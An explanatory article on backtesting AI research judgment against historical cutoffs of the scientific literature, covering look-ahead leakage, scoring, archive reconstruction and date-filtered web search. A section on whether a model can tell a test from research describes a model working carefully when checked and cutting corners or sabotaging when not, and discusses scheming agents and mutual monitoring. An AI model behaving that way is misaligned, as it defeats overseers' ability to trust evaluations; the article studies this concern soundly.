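# Training and testing AI research judgment on historical cutoffs of the scientific record

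## How research judgment is tested against the past

Research judgment is the ability to tell, before the results are known, which questions, ideas or directions will prove worth pursuing. AI researchers have begun to use old papers to measure and train this ability in language models. They show a model only what scientists knew on some past date, ask it which research would turn out to be important, and compare its answer with what happened afterwards. They call this a backtest, a term from finance, where traders test a strategy on old prices to see how it would have performed.

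The direct way to test a model's foresight is to ask it about the future and wait for the outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls this the gold standard, but it can take months or years. A backtest, which asks about the past instead, gives a score the same day. However, the answers are already in print, and most of the difficulty with backtesting is keeping them from the model.

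### A worked case

Suppose a tester gives a model the computer vision papers up to 30 June 2015, then shows it two abstracts from that month, A and B, and asks which will matter more. The model picks A. By 30 June 2020, paper A has 140 citations and paper B has 25, so the tester marks the answer right.

These two papers are invented, but real tests work the same way. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gave a model the titles, abstracts and dates of two machine-learning papers that appeared a week apart in July 2025. One proposed a new training algorithm and the other a way of generating practice data. The model had to pick the one with more citations. It correctly chose the algorithm, reasoning that algorithms stay useful longer than methods of generating data.

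The archive is the literature the model may draw on, and it stops at the as-of date, here 30 June 2015. The tester must delete every later paper and also restore author and citation statistics to their values on that date. An author's h-index (the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each) already reflects the success of paper A if the tester takes it from today's database. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting benchmark built around 98,000 recent AI papers, winds every author's publication count, citation count and h-index back to the date of the paper in question. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) includes a comparison method without this correction. The method picked the most-cited astronomy papers from before 2021 using citation counts downloaded later, which gave it a hint about which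 papers would come to be valued.

In the worked case, the model chooses between two papers from the same field and month. The papers are matched this way because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. A tester can also have the model write questions instead. In Mao's protocol, a system reads astronomy papers up to 31 December 2020 and proposes research questions, and the tester freezes the wording before looking at anything later. Mao argues that without the freeze, the wording would drift towards what the tester has since learned.

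The label is the later outcome that the tester takes as the right answer. Tong and colleagues use citation counts as a stand-in for which paper "mattered more", since nobody can look that up. They keep a pair for training only if the better-cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. The invented pair passes easily. A pair with 12 and 9 citations fails both conditions, and a pair with 100 and 90 fails the second. The filter removes differences that may be luck, but it also removes close calls, so accuracy on the remaining pairs probably overstates how well a model would do on the choices that a real research group has to make. Mao's label comes from a judge, itself a language model, that compares each frozen question with later papers and decides whether the field answered it, partly addressed it, posed it independently without settling it, or ignored it.

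The label horizon is the time between publication and the reading of the label. It is five years in the worked case, and *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) also scores questions by what a field did in the next five years. Mao recommends an as-of date at least four years back, to give scientists time to act. Ajith and colleagues count citations after only twelve months. With a short horizon, the outcome is still developing when the tester reads it, so its final value is unknown. This problem is called right-censoring. When Tong and colleagues tested their models on papers from 2025, they used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the papers were about seven to nineteen months old. A paper that gains citations slowly and becomes a classic in its sixth year counts as the loser of its pair, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation.

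The fifth part is the score, which needs some arithmetic and comes after the dates.

### Three dates on one line

The model also has its own cutoff date. Engineers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next word well across an enormous collection of text. Most of its factual knowledge comes from this stage. In fine-tuning, they continue with a much smaller set of examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or a person scores them, and the engineers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

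The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain nothing, at least by the developer's account. For current models it is recent: Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026), in *BioStudyBench*, list 30 April 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If a tester ran the worked case on GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, the dates would fall like this:

| Date | Event | What text up to this date can contain about A and B |
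|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2015 | As-of date; the archive stops | The two abstracts |
| 30 June 2020 | The tester reads the label | Five years of papers that cite A or build on it |
| 30 April 2026 | Training cutoff | Almost eleven years of surveys, lecture notes and follow-up work |
| October 2026 | The tester runs the test | Nothing more that reaches the model through training |

The model's training cutoff falls after the as-of date, which spoils the test. The archive stops in 2015, but the model's parameters already reflect what happened to A and B. It can pick A without any judgment because hundreds of later texts mention A. This problem, in which information from after the as-of date reaches the model and improves its answers, is called look-ahead leakage.

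Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that the answer to a test question can leak even if the question never appears in the training data. The events that settled the answer also produced the text written between the as-of date and the training cutoff, and a model trained on that text learns the outcome indirectly. They class a question as open to leakage if its answer became known before the cutoff, and clean if it became known afterwards. In the worked case, the answer became known almost six years before the cutoff.

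Requiring a label to fall after the model's training cutoff works for events that resolve on a single day, such as an election, but citations accumulate over time. For example, if a tester measures a June 2025 paper's citations in June 2027, the label falls after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. The training data may still cover ten months of the paper's reception, and early citations are a strong hint about later ones. To be safe with citation labels, the cutoff has to come before the papers themselves.

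Limiting a literature search to work published before a cutoff date does not remove later knowledge from the model's parameters. *IdeaScientist* (2026) describes a system for proposing research ideas whose literature search stops at 1 January 2026, and concedes that knowledge in the model's parameters "cannot be fully controlled". Its developers asked five models about ten later papers each, and no model recognised any of them. This rules out simple recall of titles, but the developers admit that the check could not detect vaguer traces. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) reports that forecasts can still benefit from leaked knowledge even when a model is told to disregard what it knows.

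Developers' cutoff dates are also approximate. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When they added a line to its instructions giving its cutoff as November 2023, it responded with the correct date, 15 November. They note that this could have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed a visit in October. They advise leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, since training data cannot postdate the release.

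The clean window is the period after a model's training cutoff for which outcomes already exist. For Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, it is about three months long. Li and colleagues test within this window, using biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. This works because their label, the study's own finding, exists on the day of publication. A five-year citation label would take too long for this window. A clean test with that label needs a model whose training data ended by October 2021, and such a model is far weaker than today's. One way around this is to use a vintage model, which is trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as the one with a 1913 cutoff in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

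### Two scores

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model's choice of paper matches the label. If it matches in 124 of 200 pairs, the accuracy is 62%. Guessing gives 50% on average.

The 50% baseline holds only if the tester asks each question once. Language models often favour whichever option comes first or last, so Tong and colleagues ask every question twice, with the papers in swapped order, and give credit only if both answers are right. A model that guesses at random each time then scores 25%, and a model that always picks the first paper scores zero. Their smallest model scored 5.3% before training, which probably reflects position bias more than research judgment. Some of the large gains that such small models show after training must come from losing that bias.

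When the model gives a probability, the Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that gives A a 0.7 probability of winning scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if A wins and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if B wins. A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Unlike accuracy, the Brier score penalises misplaced confidence. Two models that each pick the right paper in 60 of 100 pairs have the same accuracy but can have different Brier scores. If one always gives its pick a probability of 0.6, its average score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the other always gives its pick 0.95, it averages 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025, about 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving both papers in every pair a probability of 0.5. This difference matters to someone who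 has to divide a research budget between A and B.

### Three uses of the past

Researchers use the historical record for three purposes, and leakage does a different amount of damage in each.

The later scientific record can serve as a training reward. Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs from papers up to 2024 and trained models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for picking the better-cited paper and 0 otherwise. The rewards have to come from after the date of each training question, because the model is learning to predict what happens next. However, a training question set in 2018 but rewarded on papers from 2021 can give away the answer to a test question set in 2020. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) accepts later papers as rewards only if none of them is also a target in the evaluation, and it warns that an auditor must check the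 dates of the reward papers as well as the start dates of the training questions.

Researchers can also use the scientific record to test whether a training method works. They train a model on one period, test it on a later one, and compare its score with its score before training. Tong and colleagues trained on papers up to 2024 and tested on 904 pairs from 2025. Leakage in the underlying model raises both scores, so some of its effect cancels out in the comparison. Some may remain, because training can teach a model to make better use of what it had already absorbed about famous papers. To guard against this, Tong and colleagues repeated the test on papers published after each underlying model's release, and they report that the gains persisted.

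The third use is to test discovery. The tester ends the archive just before a known result and checks whether the model arrives at it. Leakage does the most harm here, because the evidence may be a single success, and a memorised answer looks the same as a discovery. King (2026) argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that rediscovering a known law can help establish competence but not creativity, since the law may have been in the training data or may have shaped the test. He rates a test with a strict as-of date higher and a live test highest. In a live test, the tester records the question, the system and the human contributions before anyone knows the result.

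Even a test without leakage can overstate a model's ability to make discoveries. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 biomedical papers published after its cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it still correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of those that were not null results. Many findings seem easy to guess once someone has chosen the question, and choosing the question is a large part of research judgment.

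### Four ways in for the future

Information from after the as-of date can enter a backtest by four routes:

- The archive lets it in when a document or search engine carries later knowledge under an old date, as when Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College.
- Labels let it in when the outcomes used as training rewards also answer test questions, much as the winner of an election reveals who won that party's primary.
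- The choice of questions lets it in when the tester can use only questions that have already resolved: a model that knows the year is 2025 can infer that Queen Elizabeth did not live to 100, because she would have reached that age only in 2026.
- Pretraining lets it in when the training data include text from between the as-of date and the training cutoff.

A careful tester can limit leakage from the archive, the labels and the questions, but usually does not control pretraining. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that cleaning the test data does not help once the information is in the model's weights. Testers also cannot measure this leakage by comparing scores from before and after the model's cutoff. A model legitimately has more information about the period just before its cutoff, and this recency effect can look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores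 alone cannot separate the two.

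## The proposals and the arguments over them

Proposals to test AI on withheld history came out of two debates. One is about whether AI systems can take over research that humans struggle to grade, especially alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The other is about whether AI systems can make major discoveries at all. Some researchers have since used withheld history for training as well as testing.

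### Clymer's check on truth-seeking agents

Many AI companies plan to hand much of their safety research to AI. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Josh Clymer (2025) answers a worry about this plan that he calls "garbage-in, garbage-out" and traces to the alignment writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth. Developers want AI to do this research because they do not know how to do it themselves, so they may be unable to tell good work from bad. Training could then teach a model to repeat their mistakes persuasively.

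Clymer suggests grading how an agent arrives at its beliefs. Graders would give the agent research questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. They would score whether the agent updates sensibly on evidence and identifies the important uncertainties.

Clymer proposes using the historical record after this training, to check whether it worked. Developers might hold out data from after 2020 and test whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and discover key results in major research fields. He also suggests holding out alignment research from 2020 to 2025 to see how much of it the agents can discover. The record serves only as a validation check, and the reward still comes from people who score the agents' reasoning.

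A good result on this check would mean that the agents' abilities extend to harder tasks than those they trained on, but not that they report their findings honestly. In Clymer's example, an agent might learn a lot about the minimum wage and still tell politicians whatever suits the prevailing ideology. He concedes that the scheme fails if the agents start out badly misaligned.

One objection in the comments on the post is that an agent trained to look like a careful reasoner will produce work that looks careful, and that ranking such work still takes time and expertise. Testing on held-out history partly answers this, because whether a forecast about 2023 is correct doesn't depend on how well it is written.

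### General relativity from 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the best-known proposal at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) reports that he thinks current tools do not generate scientific hypotheses of that calibre.

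In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis asked whether a system could come up with relativity from the information Einstein had. A web article, *The Einstein test*, credits a 2025 paper with the same test, in which the system's knowledge is frozen at a past date. It also describes a later version from Hassabis that sets the cutoff at 1905 and asks for special relativity. According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that Einstein was an extreme exception among humans, so the test would define superintelligence rather than AGI.

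The 1911 test measures invention more than research judgment. The model has to produce the theory itself, whereas a model choosing between two abstracts is given both options. In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026) thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions, but he doubts that it could come up with them. Physicists in Einstein's day had confirmed Newton's theory with great precision, and they blamed its one known failure, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to learn from. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can do the different task of choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does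 with a set of symptoms.

Zahavy's history also includes an episode that would suit a test of judgment. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had an equation close to the final one. They dropped it because they wrongly concluded that it did not reduce to Newton's law in weak, static fields, and the detour delayed them by two years. A tester could describe both routes as they stood in 1913 and ask a model which deserved more work, a question it could answer well without inventing anything.

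Invention and judgment overlap, however. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues argue in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) that novelty is easy to produce when a system can search widely, and that it is harder to estimate which new idea will be worth the effort. If they are right, a model would need judgment as well as invention to pass the 1911 test. But passing once would not show how much of the success came from choosing well and how much from checking many candidates.

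Zahavy thinks the hardest assumption to invent is that an observer cannot distinguish acceleration from gravity. Einstein had this idea in 1907 and included an early version in the review article he was then writing, so an archive that runs to 1911 would contain part of what the test is supposed to require an AI to invent.

### From a test to a training signal

Shalyt and colleagues say the best physicists have a "gut feeling" for which questions to pursue that they rarely write down, so AI systems have little direct training data for it. Models can instead learn from held-out history, which mostly lacks the reasons behind good choices but does show which choices succeeded. Tong and colleagues did this by rewarding models for picking the better-cited paper, and *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* likewise uses later papers as rewards.

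The practical motive is that experiments use computing power. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* presents research judgment as a multiplier on that power, since a model that picks the right experiment learns more from each one. A commenter on Clymer's post was less convinced that judgment is the bottleneck in safety work. He thought that AI systems that can do week-long machine-learning tasks but have no interesting ideas could speed up the work five to ten times. Another commenter replied that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the work. The reply is at least partly right, because if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would still limit the speed-up to five times.

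In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a related idea for alignment research. They discuss training a model to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will then be better at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They raise the idea largely to explain why it might fail.

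### The argument in steps

The case for learning research judgment from held-out history runs as follows:

1. The outcomes are already on record, so nobody has to grade each answer.
2. The record is large enough to train on.
3. A model that learns to predict past outcomes will also judge well about the future.

Using the historical record for labels reduces the need for expert graders. *Proof of Time* describes a benchmark that scores forecasts of citations, awards, shifts in researchers' agendas and benchmark records without exhaustive annotation by experts. These labels still depend on human judgment, since committees give awards and authors choose what to cite. A whole field can also be wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A backtest set in 1870 with a ten-year label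 horizon would probably have rewarded work on the aether, because the experiments that undermined it came in 1887.

Even so, a recorded outcome has an advantage over a live grader because a persuasive answer cannot change it. A citation count from 2020, for example, existed before the model wrote its answer. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval leaves a model with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. The advantage of recorded outcomes shrinks when another language model produces the label, as in Mao's protocol.

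The size of the record depends on the field. Ai2, the institute behind PRESCIENCE, describes a corpus of over 500,000 papers by nearly 183,000 authors. Alignment research has a much smaller record. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls it a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. He also distinguishes its empirical part, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual work that people can assess only by thinking about it. Humanity has a weaker record of reaching consensus on conceptual questions, so there are fewer trustworthy historical labels for them. The 1911 test is the extreme case, since it yields only one outcome and so gives a model almost nothing to train on.

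Much of the surviving record has already been filtered. In a Hacker News discussion around a comment by eqmvii, the writer Gwern suggested that old texts pointing towards relativity may have been more likely to survive and be digitised because later readers knew they mattered. A model trained on the surviving texts would then get a hint of relativity from what is missing.

The part of the record that a current model was not trained on is smaller still. Ai2 says its benchmark carries no risk of contamination because much of the data postdates the training cutoffs of frontier models. The benchmark's target papers end in October 2025, six months before the stated cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, so the claim no longer holds for the newest models.

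The most contested step is inferring from a model's success on past research that it will succeed on future research. Shalyt and colleagues point out that if AI systems rediscovered known theories but produced nothing comparable today, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test. Even if a model's judgment were sound, its record on the past could then overstate what it can achieve now.

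### Whether restricted knowledge cripples the model

In the comments on Clymer's post, a user named Jeremy argued that a fair test would need "hardcore knowledge restrictions", and that these could cripple a model for many kinds of research assistance. A model with knowledge of work from 2024 can recognize that a problem from 2021 is an exercise. Removing everything written after 2020 would prevent this, but would also remove the methods, software and results that a research assistant needs today. Nobody in the thread answered this point directly.

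One possible reply is that developers could test their training method on a separate model trained only on old text, then apply the method to a model with full knowledge. The objection would then apply only to the test model, which nobody needs as an assistant. However, this tests the method rather than the model people will use, and a method that works on the weaker model may behave differently on the stronger one.

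Models can also be tested on invented physics instead of the historical record. Dong Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, argues that frontier models may succeed on real physics from memory, since they have absorbed its textbooks. He described worlds with different laws and asked models to infer the rules, put them into usable form and predict new cases. In a world where force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together passed 6 of 15 runs. In a harder world they passed none of 15, because although they almost always predicted the right direction of change, they often got its size wrong by falling back on real physics.

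Such worlds keep the answer from the model without removing any of its knowledge. Shalyt and colleagues also recommend them. But they cannot replace the historical record as a source of research judgment, because no community of scientists has worked in them and nobody knows which questions about them would have proved fruitful.

### Whether the model can tell a test from research

Jeremy also wanted the restrictions to prevent a model from distinguishing original research from work that humans already know how to evaluate. A model that can tell the difference might work carefully when someone can check the answer and cut corners when nobody can. Its average score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves on work nobody can check, where it could get away with mistakes or sabotage.

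Clymer's scheme relies on agents that mostly try to do their job, for which recognising a test does no harm. He proposes that agents monitor one another for signs of slipping alignment, using behavioural evidence and tools such as lie detectors. An objection in the thread is that training tends to produce agents messier than either the earnest or the scheming kind, such as agents whose goals depend heavily on their surroundings. A backtest cannot settle this dispute because all its questions have checkable answers.

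Training on solved problems can also skew the judgment of a model that isn't deceptive. These problems all had solutions, usually within reach of the methods of the time, so a model trained on many of them may learn to expect one. Good judgment in original research includes recognising when a question can't yet be answered and giving it up.

### Whether an easier task can stand in for a harder one

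Bowkis and colleagues raise the most general objection, which concerns tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their examples include deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, so the objection applies to research judgment. Since people cannot reliably grade such a task, developers may train on an easier one, a training proxy, and hope that the skill carries over. But they cannot measure whether it did without a way to grade the harder task.

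The paper breaks this hope into separate claims, each with a counterpart for a model trained on citations. Picking the better-cited paper must go together with picking the more worthwhile research, including when the model advises on untried ideas. The model must also remain accurate on topics that did not exist during its training. Testers can check its accuracy against a later year's citations, but they cannot use citations to check whether citations track value.

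Bowkis and colleagues worry less about the change from training to real use, because developers can keep training on data from real use. This remedy would be slow for research judgment, since it may take years to find out whether a choice was right.

Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that studying how models behave on tasks people can grade can reveal a lot about their behaviour on tasks people cannot, provided the models are not scheming. Some encouraging evidence comes from a related problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The best methods reduced the failures they targeted, and the gains carried over to a held-out benchmark. However, people could score that benchmark too, so the result does not cover the tasks that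 concern Bowkis and colleagues.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest investigating the problem by training weaker models with earlier knowledge cutoffs on different proxies, then comparing them on research that others completed after those cutoffs. To study research judgment, testers might train one group of models on citation counts and another on benchmark results, then see which group better identified the alignment findings that later work confirmed.

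## Rebuilding the literature as it stood on a past date

To learn which research a model would have picked on 30 June 2015, a tester has to give it what a researcher could have read that day. Deleting every paper with a later date is not enough. Authors may have revised the older papers since then, some dates in the database may be wrong, and the citation counts and subject labels are current ones.

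### Which version of a paper

AI researchers usually post a paper on arXiv, a public server, before a conference or journal publishes it. They can replace this preprint at any time. According to the FAQ *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), arXiv keeps every version with its date, but a link without a version number leads to the latest one. A tester who downloads a 2015 paper through such a link may get text from 2018 under a 2015 date.

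Preprints are often revised. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) reports more than one version for about 40% of the computer science preprints that later reached a journal or conference, and for 27% of the rest. Many authors upload the accepted version after peer review. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014) compared the sentences of first and final versions and found that most changes were rewrites and few were typo fixes. A revised paper may include a comparison with a rival method that did not exist on the as-of date, which reveals to the model that the rival became important.

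Titles and abstracts change less. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions* (2018) found that titles barely differed between first preprint and journal article, and abstracts differed only slightly more. In a sample of 40 pairs, *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing* (2021) found 24 identical titles but 8 abstracts with substantial changes. A backtest that uses only titles and abstracts, like the one by Tong and colleagues, is therefore less risky than one that uses full text. Some risk remains because authors state their results in the abstract.

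*PACE* (2026) describes a system for proving mathematical conjectures. For each paper, the system's search tool returns the latest version released before the cutoff, with its abstract and release date. It also returns a content hash, a short code computed from the text, so that an auditor can later confirm that the text has not changed. If the search finds nothing or the service fails, the system may not fall back on the current version or the live web.

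### Which date counts

A paper's first preprint, online publication and printed issue can all have different dates. The journal date is often the last. *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions* (2016) found that authors had usually uploaded even their final arXiv version before the journal article came out. Authors can also post a new version after journal publication. *Alive publication* (2021) gives the example of a physics paper whose fourth version was posted a year after a journal had published the third.

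Suppose a preprint appears in April 2015 and the journal article in September. If the tester dates the paper to September, a model given the June archive will lack a paper that researchers had already read. If a test question is about that paper, the late date makes its finding look newer than it is, and the model may have been trained on the preprint. To prevent this, Li and colleagues dated each biomedical study in their benchmark by its earliest appearance on a preprint server or at a publisher, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints.

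Li and colleagues found that databases may return 1 January as the date when a record has only a year, so a paper from November can pass a filter set to June of that year. Their search tools therefore checked every date a second time. Across 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 records returned had a date after the cutoff. This shows that the filter worked on the dates it had, but it could not catch a paper with the wrong date in every database.

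Pandey, Kwon and Yu (2026) take a more cautious approach to citation links in *MUSES*, a benchmark for predicting which literature a researcher's next paper will draw on. When a date is imprecise, they use a link only if the latest possible date of the citing paper falls before the earliest possible as-of date. This rule treats a paper dated only "2015" as published on 31 December and leaves it out of a June 2015 archive, so it excludes some papers that researchers really had. *MUSES* and *PACE* also exclude papers published on the as-of date itself.

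The as-of date can also be too late for the question. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether a system can find the papers that inspired a project, removes everything published after the project's own paper to leave only what was available when the project began. But a project begins months or years before its paper appears, so the archive still includes work published in between.

Unlike later revisions, a paper retracted after the cutoff should stay in the archive, but the tester should remove the retraction notice and any mark that a database has added to the title. If a journal retracted a 2014 paper in 2018, a researcher in June 2015 would have taken it as sound. Deleting the paper would remove a false lead that researchers at the time had to deal with. Likewise, an error should stay in the archive until the date someone corrected it.

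### Citation counts and author records

To find a paper's citation count on a past date, the tester needs a list of the citing papers with their dates, and counts only those from before the as-of date. The tester then has to recompute the author's h-index from these counts.

Suppose an author had four papers on 30 June 2015, with 30, 12, 3 and 1 citations. Three of them had at least 3 citations, so the author's h-index was 3. By 2020 the same papers had 90, 40, 11 and 6 citations, and a fifth, the successful paper A from the worked case, had 140. The h-index was then 5, partly because of paper A.

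PRESCIENCE, by Ajith and colleagues, handles this well. For each paper to be forecast, it provides author statistics as they stood at the earlier date, the authors' earlier publications, and the paper's citation count month by month, so a tester can look up the count at a chosen point. The team also regrouped papers by author with a separate tool, because a manual check showed it to be more accurate than the database's current grouping. Without this step, the publication records of two people with the same name could be merged.

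When an AI agent searches the PRESCIENCE archive, a filter removes the target paper (the one to be forecast) from the results, along with anything published on or after the same day. It also removes any paper that has the same title as the target or whose abstract shares 50 or more consecutive characters with the target's. The last two checks catch earlier-dated copies of the target, which a date filter would let through.

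Lists of later citations are easy to overlook. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a literature-search task whose tools are filtered by date, except for the lists of papers that cite a given paper. A model that opens a 2015 paper can therefore see which later papers cited it. Li and colleagues remove these lists.

A paper's venue can also reveal the answer. *PreprintResolver* (2023) notes that arXiv asks authors to add the journal article's identifier to the preprint record after publication. Today's record of a June 2015 preprint may therefore show that a leading journal later accepted it, which nobody could have known in June. The tester has to delete the venue unless the acceptance was public by the cutoff date.

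### Names that came later

Labels can give a model information about the future even when every paper in the archive predates the cutoff. The topic labels in PRESCIENCE, which is otherwise carefully dated, are an example. Ajith and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, with internet access, for about 200 AI research topics active between October 2023 and September 2024. They then edited the list by hand to better cover their dataset, which runs to September 2025. A March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 labeled the papers using the resulting 202 topics.

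One of the 202 topics is "Diffusion models for image synthesis". In 2015, the diffusion model was a new idea with very few papers. A tester who put this label on one of those papers would reveal that the idea later became a field, and the model being tested could pick the paper for that reason alone. The gap in PRESCIENCE is much shorter, a year or two, so its topic names probably reveal less. They also can't have helped the methods that Ajith and colleagues tested on topic trends, because those methods extrapolate from counts, but a language model asked to forecast the same trends would read the names.

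A safer scheme uses only categories that existed on the cutoff date, or groups the old papers by content and names each group with words from those papers.

The choice of which papers to keep in an archive can reveal which ones were later cited. Pandey and colleagues have systems search a pool of 2.33 million papers, all but 100,000 of which were included because some researcher's next paper in the benchmark cites them. Each system can see only papers from before its as-of date, but work that nobody later cited is largely missing from the pool. PRESCIENCE has a milder form of the same problem, since its older papers were included because they are linked to a later paper or to that paper's authors. Selecting papers this way makes the archive easier to handle, but it removes many of the papers with little later influence that a researcher in 2015 had to sort through to find the good ones.

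### Date filters on web search

Many testers skip the reconstruction and let the model search the web with a date filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They used 393 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus and set the cutoff at the day each question opened. For each question, they ran 10 to 20 searches with Google's "before:" filter and fetched about 100 pages. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo's date-range filter, which gave usable results for 389 questions.

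OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then graded every page from 0 to 4. A 3 meant that the page contained a major hint from after the cutoff, and a 4 meant that it contained the answer. On 134 pages that people had also graded, the model gave the same grade 76% of the time, treating grades 0 and 1 as equal.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
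| Questions with at least one page graded 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page graded 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The rates per question depend on how many pages a system reads. For the questions in the forecasting test below, an average of only 2.6 pages per question gave the answer, so a system that read ten pages per question would encounter fewer leaks than one that read a hundred.

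To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. With no search results, its Brier score was 0.244, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its score was 0.242 with pages that had no leaks and 0.108 with pages graded 3 or 4.

This comparison probably overstates how large the effect would be in an ordinary backtest. All 93 questions had at least one page that gave the answer, and the model received the leaky pages without the 70 or so clean ones from the same searches. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page the same way both times. Still, anyone who trusted the filter would see a score of 0.108 as excellent forecasting.

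#### Pages that change after their date

The simplest cause is that someone edits a page and its date stays the same. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but that its editors kept updating through 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text had not changed, but the website now showed a snippet beside it about a launch in December 2023.

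Checking the date on a page does not reliably keep out later information. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also give away the answer by leaving something out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

Older cutoffs leaked more. With Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025, presumably because editors had had more time to change the pages. Backtests of research judgment often use even earlier cutoffs. However, the test questions were mostly about news and politics, and scientific papers change less than news sites, so these rates may not apply to scientific literature.

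#### Rankings that reflect later events

Later knowledge can also affect how a search engine ranks old pages, even if nobody has edited them. Paleka and colleagues' search for "jan 6", described earlier, returned an old article on the Electoral College because of what happened in 2021. El Lahib and colleagues describe a system by the company FutureSearch that returns only pages saved before a question resolved, but ranks them using live Google results. Its developers acknowledge that the ranking may still reflect what is relevant today. The audit did not measure how much of the leakage came from ranking.

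A literature search tool that sorts by today's citations would put paper A at the top of the list for June 2015. Pandey and colleagues avoid this in their popularity ranking by counting only citations from before the as-of date. Later information is harder to remove from search by meaning, which relies on an encoder, a model that turns each paper into a list of numbers so that related papers end up close together. Encoders for scientific text often learn from citation links. If some of those links are from after the as-of date, the encoder may place a paper close to the topic it later became important for.

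### Old and new evidence on drug targets

In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the benefit of retrieved evidence disappears when the evidence is properly dated. The models had to predict which drug targets (the molecules in the body, usually proteins, that drugs act on) would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in the following year.

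The evidence came from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as "this gene is associated with this pathway". Each link has a date, so the graph can be rebuilt as it stood at the end of any year from 2020 onward. For each target, the researchers gave the model up to eight chains of at most three links connecting the target to the disease.

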